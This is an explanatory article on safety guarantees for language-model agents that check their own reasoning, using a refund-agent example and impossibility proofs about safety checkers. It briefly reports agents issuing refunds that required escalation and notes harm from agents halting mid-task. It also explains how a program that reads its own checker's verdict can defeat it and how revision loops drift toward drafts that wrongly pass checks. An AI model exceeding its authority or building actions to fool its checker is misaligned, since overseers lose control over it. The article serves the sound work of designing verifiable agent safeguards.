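# Safety guarantees for AI agents that monitor and correct their own reasoning

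## How a reflexive control loop works and what a guarantee would say

A reflexive control loop is a procedure in which an AI agent checks its own reasoning for errors and revises it before answering or acting. These agents run on large language models, which are programs trained to continue text, and companies now connect them to tools that issue payments, edit databases and run code. Some of these actions can't be undone, so it is useful to catch mistakes beforehand. Developers have built many such loops, and some measurably help, but it is harder to prove anything about them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce the behaviour of language-model agents, and found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task.

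A guarantee here is a proven statement that, if certain assumptions hold, every run of the agent meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the agent must or must not do. Weaker guarantees cover only most runs, or the average over many runs. Dantas and colleagues write the basic case as π ⊨ φ, which means that the plan π, a finite sequence of actions, satisfies the formula φ.

### An agent that issues refunds

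Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) divides such an agent into a model, a memory, a reasoning pattern, tools and guardrails, with ordinary program code that repeatedly calls the model and feeds it the results. The model can request a payment only by outputting text that asks for a tool call, which conventional software then executes or declines. A check can therefore be added between the request and its execution.

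The shop has two rules. One is "never pay more than the remaining budget". A few lines of code can enforce it. If the budget is B and the agent requests a payment a, the code pays only when 0 ≤ a ≤ B, and then lowers the budget to B − a. The budget starts at or above zero and no permitted payment takes it below zero, so it stays at or above zero whatever the model's reasoning. This proof holds for any model, provided that every payment passes through this code and that the code reads and lowers the budget in a single step. If reading and lowering were separate steps, two copies of the agent could both see a budget of $80 and each pay out $60.

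The shop's other rule is "refund only justified complaints". The database has no column recording whether a complaint is justified, so someone or something has to read the complaint, look at the evidence and interpret the policy.

Real instructions mix rules that code can check with rules that require a reader's judgment. The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) works under eight rules. One requires it to refund exactly the amount that an eligibility check authorised, and code can compare those figures. Another allows it to tell the customer only what its observations support, and a reader has to judge whether it did. The agent in *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses generated code to work out dates, allowances and balances, and a separate reading model to judge the rest. But a language model writes that code from the policy's prose and could misinterpret the policy, so the code could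 be wrong.

### One pass of the loop

The design goes back to *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which one model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it using the comments. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model whose written lessons carry over to the next attempt. The paper lists "not having a formal guarantee for success" among the method's disadvantages.

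Suppose a customer bought two kettles at $45 each and one arrived cracked. The refund budget is currently $80. The agent reads the complaint and the order, then drafts an action to refund $90, the order total.

The next step is the check, which is often done by the same model, prompted to look for mistakes. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, because no information enters from outside the model. External feedback instead comes from a source such as a test, a database or a proof checker. Here, the budget code provides it by finding that 90 is more than 80. A checker is sound if it never approves a violation, and complete if it approves everything the specification allows. The budget code is both for the budget rule, but a model rereading its own prose is not guaranteed to be either.

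*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting an error, locating it and correcting it as distinct abilities that need separate measurements. In the kettle example, the result "over budget" doesn't identify whether the price, the quantity or the choice of items was wrong. To diagnose the error, the model has to work out that it used the order total where it needed the price of one kettle.

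It then revises the draft to $45. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a similar exchange about where to send a refund. The customer wanted the money on a Mastercard. Software checked the proposed destination against the order's payment record, blocked the tool call and returned the reason. The agent explained the restriction, the customer accepted a refund to the original gift card, and the agent resubmitted the return with that destination.

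After each check the loop either stops or repeats, and what makes that decision matters a great deal. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which answers that the model judges correct skip diagnosis and repair, so any error that the check misses remains. Madaan and colleagues found this problem in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances. A missed error can also affect later tasks. In the coding agent that Wang, Quan and colleagues (2025) built in *Reflection-Driven Control for Trustworthy Code Agents*, code that the model labels "SAFE" skips repair and goes into the agent's memory as a safe case, which later repairs may draw on.

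When an agent is handling a refund, the loop can end in a decision other than payment. *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules* (2026) works through a $60 refund against a refundable balance of $80. The agent should allow the refund if ownership, permission, currency and dispute checks all pass. It should ask a question if permission is unknown, deny the refund if permission is confirmed to be lacking, and refer the case to a human if there is a dispute freeze. Refusal is not always the cautious option, because an agent can do harm by halting halfway through a task, as *From Refusal to Recovery* points out.

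### Plant, sensor and controller

Control theory, the engineering mathematics of feedback, has names for these parts. The plant is the thing under control, the sensor measures it, and the controller decides the correction. In a heated house these are the rooms with their heater, the thermometer and the thermostat's switching rule. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, carry the vocabulary over to language models and write one round of correction as

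y(t+1) = G(x, y(t), u(t))

where x is the task, y(t) the answer after t rounds, u(t) the correction instruction and G the language model. For the kettles, x is the complaint with the order, y(0) is "refund $90", u(0) is "use the price of the cracked item", and y(1) is "refund $45".

In the paper's worked example, a model is asked for the total discount when a store takes 20% off and then another 15% off the reduced price. The model answers 35%. The sensor combines three readings into an error score. Only three of five fresh attempts agree, which gives a disagreement of 0.4. The model rates its confidence in the relevant step at 35 out of 100, which gives a doubt of 0.65. A check of whether each step follows from the last flags the step, which counts as 1. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the error score is about 0.64, above the 0.3 that triggers a correction. The controller then picks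 an instruction to match the error type, in this case to show the multiplication, and the model returns 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, a discount of 32%.

The scheme is neat, but GPT-4 writes the answer and also produces every reading used to check it: the five attempts, the confidence rating and the logic check. Only the controller is mostly fixed templates. In Self-Refine, a single model fills all three roles. A faulty heater doesn't make a thermometer misread, but the misunderstanding that led a model to write a bad draft can also lead it to approve that draft. Agreement between repeated runs is also weaker evidence than one would hope. On hard questions, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently, and 52 of them were wrong. Wibowo and Polyzos conclude that "reflection alone provides no safety guarantees", and that the integrity of the feedback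 source matters most.

G is also harder to describe mathematically than a heated house. An engineer can write down roughly how fast a room warms, but nobody has such an equation for a language model. G is random too, so the same x, y(t) and u(t) can lead to different answers.

### The kinds of guarantee

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines two kinds of requirement on a program, safety and liveness. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends just repeats its last state) and a property as a set of executions. P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can make satisfy P. "Never overspend the budget" is a safety property, because a violation is visible in the log as soon as the budget goes negative. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation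 that satisfies P. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, and no finite log can refute it. Adding a deadline, such as "within three days", turns it into a safety property, because a violation is visible in the log once three days pass without an answer.

A safety guarantee alone does not make an agent useful, because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the software newsletter Computer Things observes. A refund agent that never issues refunds, for example, will never overspend. Dantas and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly while satisfying φ, on which an agent that does nothing scores zero. Safety and task completion can also conflict. If the shop promises to refund every justified complaint eventually, but its budget is fixed, it cannot keep that promise once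 a justified complaint arrives after the money runs out.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property one can require of a single run is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) contains 30 such properties for agents, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is always or eventually true.

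Control theorists usually ask instead about stability, which means that after a disturbance the system stays near the desired state or returns to it. They typically prove this by finding a Lyapunov function, a number computed from the state whose steady decrease shows that the system is settling. For the refund agent, a disturbance might be a misleading sentence in the complaint. A related guarantee is convergence, which means that the answers stop changing over successive rounds. The shop would like the answers to converge to the correct one, which is a much stronger guarantee.

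In the kettle example, the budget code has rejected $90 because only $80 remains. If the model trims the refund to $80 instead of finding its mistake, the check passes. Every later round returns $80 again, so the loop has converged, but the shop has overpaid by $35. The loop's dynamics don't show the overpayment. Wu and colleagues stop their loop when the error score changes by less than 0.05 between rounds, and a score stuck at 0.64 meets that condition as well as a score stuck at zero. In their tests on 440 reasoning problems, 81.2% of runs converged and 79.8% ended with the right answer, so at least 1.4% of runs must have converged on a wrong answer, and the real share could be far larger. Runs can also end with the right answer without converging. When Wu and colleagues only told the model to reconsider, 48.3% of runs converged but 61.2% ended with the right answer.

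The $80 refund also shows an agent reasoning badly but acting safely, at least by the budget rule. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a larger case. An operator demanded an immediate $1,200 refund from an agent whose role allowed $500 per call, and the agent was supposed to escalate. With the limit built into the route to the refund tool, the software blocked the one attempt to exceed $500, and no refund above that amount went out. However, nine refunds under the cap did go out when the workflow required escalation. A team of agents with no amount check in the tool behaved properly in 57 of 60 trials, which is a good record but doesn't guarantee proper behavior in the next trial. The cap's guarantee is also narrow. A per-call limit alone would not stop three $400 refunds, so the budget rule needs a running total.

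Where certainty is out of reach, a probability bound may be enough, such as "with probability at least 0.999, a refund the agent issues is justified". This describes the distribution of runs, so no single log can confirm or refute it. Even at 0.999, errors become likely over many refunds. If the probability is exactly 0.999 and errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 refunds are all justified is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. Errors may well not be independent, because the agent will repeat a misreading of the policy wherever the policy applies. The bound also holds only for customers like those used to estimate it, so it doesn't cover customers who have since learned which phrases get a refund approved.

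The weakest guarantee on offer concerns regret. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) defines it as the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's expected reward, summed over all steps up to T:

Regret(T) = Σ (R_max − E[R_t])

An agent has low long-run regret if this sum grows more slowly than T, so that the average gap shrinks towards zero. Suppose the number of excess errors equals the square root of the number of refunds. The agent has then made 100 excess errors after 10,000 refunds and 1,000 after a million. The excess error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but ten times as many customers have been wronged. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this type for Reflexion-style agents in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, and they state that they do not require every reflection to help.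 They compare the agent with the best procedure in a chosen class that respects the same resource limits, with each procedure facing the consequences of its own earlier actions. If every procedure in the class is poor, an agent with no regret can be poor too. The proof checker Lean has verified their reasoning, but the theorem holds only under certain conditions, and Lean can't check whether a particular shop's agent meets them.

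### Semantic variability

All of these guarantees need a stable connection between the text an agent reads or writes and what that text means. Language models provide only a loose connection. This looseness is called semantic variability, and it has three sources.

A model can give different answers to "the lid is cracked" and "there's a crack in the lid", because the same complaint in different words is a different input. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and took five samples per wording, which let them separate the effect of rewording from the effect of asking again. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, two answers from the model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.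 Rewording had a larger effect than resampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. Rewording doesn't affect the budget code, because $45 is the same number however the customer words the complaint.

Repeated runs differ even when the wording doesn't change. Some of this variation is deliberate, because models usually pick each next word with some randomness. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always take its likeliest next word, removes most of it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of software that strips personal details from medical notes, attributes the rest to the serving hardware. Rounding in parallel arithmetic depends on the order of operations, requests go to different machines, and one changed word early in a long output alters everything after it. For agents,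 *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that identical requests mostly led to the same tools in the same order (a similarity of 0.87 out of 1) but with less similar arguments (0.69). The varying arguments had no detectable effect on task success in that benchmark, but they could matter in a refund tool, where one of the arguments is the amount.

The remaining source is ambiguous wording, which a better model would not necessarily resolve. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines cases where a written policy is silent or contradicts itself, so a competent agent could defend more than one action. *DRIP-R* (2026) builds a test of such cases from a real retailer's policy documents, after finding that earlier benchmarks relied on short, clean, artificial ones. For example, two experienced clerks might disagree about whether a complaint is justified when a kettle works but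 its colour doesn't match the photograph, and the policy may not settle it. Before anyone can prove that the agent refunds only justified complaints, somebody has to choose a meaning for "justified" and write it as a formula. Models are not yet dependable at writing such formulas either. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, between 24.8% and 34.2% of machine translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. A proof built on one of the other translations would be valid, but it would apply to a different rule from the shop's.

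## Impossibility proofs: what no safety checker can decide

Even if the shop writes its rule as a formula that means what it should, something still has to check the agent's plan against the formula. A few lines of code can check a single request to pay $45. But the refund agent might also write a script that works through a thousand complaints overnight, and a checker would have to read the script and decide whether it may run. If scripts can use the full power of an ordinary programming language and run for any length of time, no checker can get every case right, even for a rule as simple as "never pay from the reserve account".

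### The halting problem

The proofs rest on a 1936 result by Alan Turing. Some programs finish, while others run forever because they are stuck in a loop or are searching for something that doesn't exist. The halting problem is to decide, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will finish. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case.

Suppose a program D could take the text of any program and an input, always stop, and correctly output whether the program "halts" or "runs forever" on that input. Then anyone could write a program G that takes a program's text and uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. G loops forever if D outputs "halts" and stops if D outputs "runs forever". When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what D outputs, so D is wrong either way and can't exist.

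If a program halts, running it will eventually show this. Running a program can't show that it never halts, because however long it has run, it might still halt at the next step. Call a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually answers "yes" for every program in the set and never answers "yes" for any other program, though it may run forever on those. The set of programs that halt is confirmable, but the set of programs that never halt is not. If it were, one could solve the halting problem by alternating between the procedures for the two sets until one answered "yes".

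### A safe program that no checker can clear

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to prove that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the same construction to a case closer to the refund agent, in which an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run.

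Let the forbidden act be a payment from the shop's reserve account, and call a program safe if it never makes one. Suppose a checker C eventually approves every safe program and never approves an unsafe one. C has no time limit, and it may never return an answer for an unsafe program.

1. Pick any program M and any input w. Write a new program P with the instructions "simulate M on w, and if the simulation finishes, pay out the reserve". The simulation is internal, so nothing M does reaches the shop's accounts.
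2. If M halts on w, P pays out the reserve and is unsafe. If M never halts on w, P stays in the simulation forever and is safe.
3. C therefore approves P exactly when M never halts on w.
4. So C provides a way to confirm, for every M and w, that M never halts. No procedure can do that, and C does not exist.

Pérez-Acle gives a short example of such a program. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The program tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden act if it reaches an even number that is not such a sum. It is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18 or proved the conjecture, so no gatekeeper can currently certify the program. A proof would settle this case, but by the theorem every sound checker would still miss some safe program, which may differ from one checker to another.

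Alfonseca and colleagues went further and concluded that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine. Their argument assumes that the machine can run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge disputed that this conclusion follows from the theorem. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers need to judge the program they are building, not arbitrary programs, and that they could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. *Design, implement and verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly that someone making a calculator needs one program that adds, not a way to sort all programs into those that add and those that don't. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced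 AI, but even he accepts that they can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe.

A system that could run any program need not run an unpredictable one. CSER gives the example of people, who could execute any program with pencil and paper but mostly do not. Yet the wider claim that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably keeps recurring. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, a recent paper in PNAS Nexus, argues for it from Gödel's theorem and the halting problem.

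CSER's reply is right about most software. It is weaker for language-model agents with a code tool, because these agents run code the model has just written. The developer doesn't know in advance what that code will be and can only restrict which programs the tool accepts.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result. Take any property of the function that a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has it. The proof works like the one above. Suppose the program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and q has it. Given M and w, write a program that first simulates M on w and then, if the simulation finishes, behaves like q. This program has the property exactly when M halts, so deciding the property would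 decide halting. (If the program that never outputs anything has the property, start from a q that lacks it.)

Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it contains a payment instruction, or facts about the first few steps of a run. The Alignment Forum's page *Rice's theorem* gives the example of whether a program halts within five steps, which anyone can check by running it for five steps.

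Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can tell in general whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, found that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent, contained or moral, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible. Fox's finding does not affect the reserve-account proof, because that proof uses the halting problem directly and concerns one specific forbidden operation.

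### Rules that fail in both directions

Pérez-Acle imagines two rulebooks, one listing what is permitted and the other what is forbidden. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can verify in finite time. For example, the certificate that a program pays out the reserve is the number of steps it takes to do so. Such a rulebook can describe a set completely if and only if the set is confirmable, so for the reserve-account rule the forbidden list can be complete but the permitted list can't.

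Two other common rules are even harder to check. One is confidentiality, which requires a program that receives a secret, here a single bit h, to publish the same thing whether h is 0 or 1. A program could simulate M and publish h only if the simulation finishes. If M never halts, the program publishes nothing and complies, so confirming compliance would confirm that M never halts. Another program could publish 0 immediately when h is 0, but when h is 1, simulate M first and publish 0 only if the simulation finishes. If M never halts, this program publishes 0 when h is 0 and nothing when h is 1. That reveals the secret, so confirming the leak would also confirm that M never halts.

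This second half depends on what an observer can see. Pérez-Acle's observer sees the published values, but not when they appear or whether a silent program has stopped. If the observer could also see when each value appeared, any leak would become visible after finitely many steps, and a checker could confirm it.

The other rule is that the program must eventually answer every customer. Consider a program that, given customer number n, simulates M for n steps, then hangs if M has halted and answers otherwise. It answers every customer if and only if M never halts. A second program ignores the customer number, simulates M and answers only if M halts, so it answers no customers if and only if M never halts. Neither compliance nor violation is therefore confirmable for this rule either.

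| Rule | Can a checker confirm every violation? | Can a checker confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every input | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps and finitely many inputs | Yes | Yes, but the worst case costs about T steps |

This pattern arises because finite evidence can establish only what a finite record of events settles. Pérez-Acle proves that, for rules about visible behaviour, a category of programs is confirmable exactly when a machine can list finite records such that a program belongs to the category if and only if its behaviour includes everything in at least one of them. A finite record can show that a program paid from the reserve, and nothing the program does later can undo that, but no finite record can show that a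 program never pays from the reserve.

A quick test of whether compliance with a rule about visible behaviour can always be confirmed is whether the rule forbids a program that runs forever and does nothing visible. If the rule permits that program, compliance can't always be confirmed, and if it forbids it, violations can't always be confirmed, because a program that has done nothing so far may be about to act. Rule writers can use this test to choose rules whose compliance can be confirmed. One example is "On complaint 17, the script writes to the audit log before it does anything else", because the first visible event shows whether the script complied. The rule has to name the complaint because no finite record covers infinitely many of them.

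### A program that consults its checker

Any sound checker must fail to approve some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one down. Let V be the code that verifies certificates. Write a program q with the instructions "search for a certificate with which V approves q, and if you find one, pay out the reserve". A program can refer to its own text, for instance by copying the part of memory that holds its code. If V accepted any certificate for q, q would find it and pay out the reserve, and V would have approved an unsafe program. V is sound, so no such certificate exists. The search never ends and q never pays out the reserve, so q is a safe program that V can't approve.

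Since q consists of V plus a fixed wrapper, a rulebook of n bits fails to approve a safe program of about n bits. Adding q to the permitted list creates a new rulebook, which misses a new safe program. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. No checker approved its q, and no q acted within 100,000 steps. The wrapper took up more than 900 characters each time, so "about n bits" is more accurate for long rulebooks than for short ones.

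The corresponding proof for the rule about answering customers needs a small repair. Its program answers only after failing to find a certificate, but an unlimited search never ends in failure, so the program would never answer. The proof works if the program tries only the first n certificates for customer n.

A reader who trusts V can follow the argument and see that q is safe. If V could prove its own soundness, it could approve q by the same reasoning, which would make V unsound. Gödel's and Löb's theorems restrict this kind of self-certification.

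Real shops limit how long a script can run. With a limit of T steps, the question becomes decidable, because a checker can run the script in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of its environment, and watch what it does. Ideally, a checker would read the code and answer sooner. For any checker D that always gives an answer, we can write a program d that runs D on d's own code with the limit T. The program d then pays out the reserve if D's verdict is "permitted" and stops if it is "forbidden".

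Suppose T = 1,024 and a checker simulates only the first half of the permitted run. After 513 steps it has found no violation and returns "permitted". At step 515, well within the limit, d pays out the reserve. Returning "forbidden" at the same moment would also be wrong, because d would then stop without doing anything. A checker can be right about d only if it returns "permitted" so late that d reaches its limit before it can act on the verdict.

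In general, if D takes t steps to judge d, then

c · g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀

where ℓ is the length of D's input, which grows only with the logarithm of T, g is the overhead of running one program inside another, and c and c₀ are constants. When the overhead is proportional to running time, D needs at least a fixed fraction of T. In the worst case, then, reading the code is no cheaper than running it in the sandbox, up to a constant factor. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against their own versions of d, at eight limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time. The other seven, including one that searched the text for the forbidden operation and one that flipped a coin, were wrong every time.

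Limiting a program's memory helps no more than limiting its running time. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it hasn't misbehaved after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and never will misbehave. But for some programs, a checker that is always correct must take on the order of 2^m steps. With 100 bits of memory, 2^m steps would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

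### When the checker is part of the agent

To defeat its checker, d needs access to it. In a reflexive control loop, the part of the agent that writes the draft may well have that access, because the checker is inside the same agent, as in Self-Refine.

Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must itself use at least roughly m bits. If it used much less, a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts would also fit into m bits, and the checker would misjudge it. A checker built into an agent has only part of the agent's memory. Unless the rest of the agent is very small, the checker can't be right about every program of the agent's size, though it might still be right about the agent itself.

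Whether the problem arises depends on how the loop is wired. The trick in d works because d chooses its action after seeing the verdict. If the check instead judges finished text, such as "refund $45", and the software then executes exactly what was approved, the verdict can release or block the action but can't change it, and checking whether 45 is at most 80 is easy. The problem returns if the agent can alter the plan after approval, if the draft is a script that can call the checker while it runs, or if the check is supposed to cover everything the agent will ever do, not just this draft.

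A universal checker remains impossible even though language models are random and a drafting model therefore can't be sure of reproducing the verdict in advance. Pérez-Acle proves that if a coin-flipping checker were right with probability at least 2/3 on every program, it could be turned into a deterministic checker that is always right. The deterministic checker would add up the probabilities of the coin-flipping checker's possible runs until one answer passed one half. Randomness in the agent doesn't help either, because the agent still submits one definite script at a time.

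### Agents that must halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems and propose building only systems that are certain to stop. An ordinary neural network always finishes because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic per input. If its input has L bits, one could in principle run all 2^L inputs and check each output with a judge function, a program that accepts or rejects outputs. A complaint of 100 characters at 8 bits each would require more than 10^240 runs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest judging each output as the system produces it and replacing any rejected output with a harmless one. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction, much as the budget code keeps the budget above zero. They note that the main difficulty is defining the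 judge.

Developers cap the length of each output, so each call to the model ends, but an outer program that calls the model again until its check passes may never stop. Some methods deliberately prolong the reasoning. One, used with a model called s1, suppresses the marker that ends the model's thinking and appends the word "Wait". Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. For the refund agent, that could mean passing the case to a person after five rounds.

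Melo and colleagues also write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. That is too strong if the inputs are unlimited. *Design, implement and verify* gives a counterexample, a function for adding a and b. It runs some program T for up to a steps, returns a + b − 1 if T halts in that time, and returns a + b otherwise. The function always stops, but it adds correctly for all inputs only if T never halts. Pérez-Acle proves the same point for programs that always terminate. So the inputs must be limited as well as the running time, as they are in Melo and colleagues' 2^L calculation. Melo and colleagues add that a decidable system isn't necessarily an aligned one.

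### Checkers that may refuse

Alfonseca and colleagues expected a practical checker to have, at best, a small but positive error rate. But a checker can avoid the more serious error, approving an unsafe program, by refusing every program it can't prove safe. Its only mistakes are then refusals of safe programs.

Pérez-Acle's admission theorem states when this is good enough. Let P be the set of all permitted programs and O the set of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A of admitted programs with

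O ⊆ A ⊆ P

so that A contains everything in O and nothing forbidden. A gatekeeper that always answers exists exactly when some decidable A satisfies this. If it may keep some programs waiting forever, a confirmable A is enough. The shop may only need scripts that go through a list of orders, look up each price and request at most one refund per order within the budget. Code can recognise a fixed template of this kind by reading the text, and the shop loses nothing by refusing the Goldbach program. But if the shop obliges itself to admit every safe program, no suitable A exists.

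Widely used software works this way. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier admits only extension programs it can prove safe. Ethereum limits how much computation each transaction can use. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that the receiver checks. Software can also let a script start and block the forbidden payment when the script attempts it, but then it is no longer judging the script in advance. A reflexive loop suits a strict gatekeeper fairly well, because the agent can respond to a refusal by rewriting its script in a form the gatekeeper accepts.

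Crude lists reject many permitted models, though. Pérez-Acle took models with only a few states, for which exact answers are available, and admitted only those in which the forbidden act appears nowhere. This admitted 71.9% of the permitted three-state models but only 47.3% of the permitted five-state models. For confidentiality, a list that allowed no publication at all admitted 35.3% of the permitted three-state models and 10.9% of the permitted five-state models. A better list would admit more, so these figures reflect how crude the lists are, not a loss that the theorems make unavoidable.

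### How rare the hard cases are

As Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) remarked in an early version of their paper, people launch apps on their phones every day without a proof that this won't start a nuclear war, yet they are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. To test whether such confidence is reasonable for small programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. The test ran each program for H steps and permitted it if nothing forbidden had happened by then.

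Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the test wrongly permitted 30.2% at H = 8, 2.9% at H = 16 and 0.2% at H = 32. It missed two programs at H = 64 and none from H = 128 on. Somebody can always write a program that runs safely for more than H steps before doing something unsafe, but random programs seldom do this.

One kind of error did not shrink with more steps. At 64 steps or more, the confidentiality test still wrongly forbade between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle examined the errors that remained at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that all of them came from programs that publish the same endless sequence at different speeds for the two secrets, so one report is longer than the other wherever the test stops.

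These results are only partly reassuring. Pérez-Acle excluded programs whose true status no available method could settle, which would include a program containing a Goldbach-like puzzle. Random strings of up to 24 instructions also don't resemble the scripts that language models write. A reflexive loop rewrites a draft until it passes the check, rather than sampling at random, so if the check wrongly passes some bad drafts, the loop will tend to end on those. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is rare for ordinary programs and certain for programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. The simulations don't address where a revision loop's drafts fall between these two cases, which is an empirical question.

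### Systems that change themselves

A safety proof for an agent may no longer hold after the agent modifies itself. Even Reflexion's written lessons change an agent a little. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) argues that no algorithm can decide, for general systems, whether a safety proof survives self-modification, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate. Only some steps of its argument hold. The paper represents self-modification as a computable operation Φ that turns a program x into its successor Φ(x).

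The central theorem holds. It concerns the programs whose status Φ preserves, meaning that x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. Suppose that what Φ(x) computes depends only on what x computes, that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that the program that computes nothing is unsafe and remains unsafe under Φ. Then whether Φ preserves the status of x depends only on the function x computes. Φ preserves the status of some programs but not others, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ preserves its status.

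Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. There, "safe" means "gives an output on every input", and Φ turns a program x into a successor that can give an output only on input 0. The successor is never safe, so an algorithm that always prints "not preserved" is right for every x known to be safe. The undecidability in the theorem came from not knowing whether x was safe.

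A system can also keep its certificate while it continues to change. Suppose the refund agent rewrites its greeting after every conversation but cannot alter or bypass the budget code. Its behaviour never settles, but the budget proof holds after every rewrite.

The paper also argues that adding supervisors doesn't help, because the reliability of the topmost supervisor is itself undecidable. But only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. Whether one particular supervisor will remain reliable is a single question with a fixed answer, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. We may be unable to prove whether that supervisor will remain reliable, but Rice's theorem doesn't establish this.

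Another theorem concerns checkers that judge a system only by its outputs on a finite set of test inputs. For any such checker that doesn't reject correct results, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of systems that pass every test at every stage but misbehave on some input outside the tests. The theorem is correct, and it is a fair warning to anyone who retests an agent on the same examples after each update. Gumbau Mezquita extends the conclusion to every checker that finishes in finite time, arguing that it can inspect only finitely much behaviour. But a checker that reads code can cover infinitely many cases in finite time. The budget proof, for example, takes a few lines and covers every amount the agent could request.

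Gumbau Mezquita makes a smaller error about finite machines, inferring from the assumption that P ≠ PSPACE that the hardest checks have no sub-exponential procedure. P ≠ PSPACE is the conjecture that some problems solvable with polynomial memory cannot be solved in polynomial time (for example, n² or n³ steps for an input of size n). It does not rule out growth rates between polynomial and exponential, such as n^(log n).

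Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, derives a limit of a different kind, from statistics instead of computability. A gate accepts or rejects a long series of self-modifications. Let δₙ be the risk it allows at the nth step and TPRₙ the share of safe modifications it accepts there. The designer wants the sum of all δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk is bounded, and the sum of all TPRₙ to be infinite, so that useful changes keep getting through. If the gate is a classifier and the distributions of safe and unsafe changes overlap, Scrivens obtains

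TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

for constants C and β. If the risk falls like 1/n^p, the bound on acceptance falls like 1/n^(pβ), which has a finite sum when pβ is greater than 1. With p = 2, β = 0.75 and C = 1, for example, the sum is about 2.6. If one safe change came up at each step, the gate would let through fewer than three of them on average, however long the series ran. No self-referential program is necessary for this, so it could affect quite ordinary systems. The limit applies to gates that have to guess from overlapping evidence. It doesn't apply to a gate that admits a change only with a checkable proof that the budget code still works.

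## Logical limits on an agent that certifies its own reasoning

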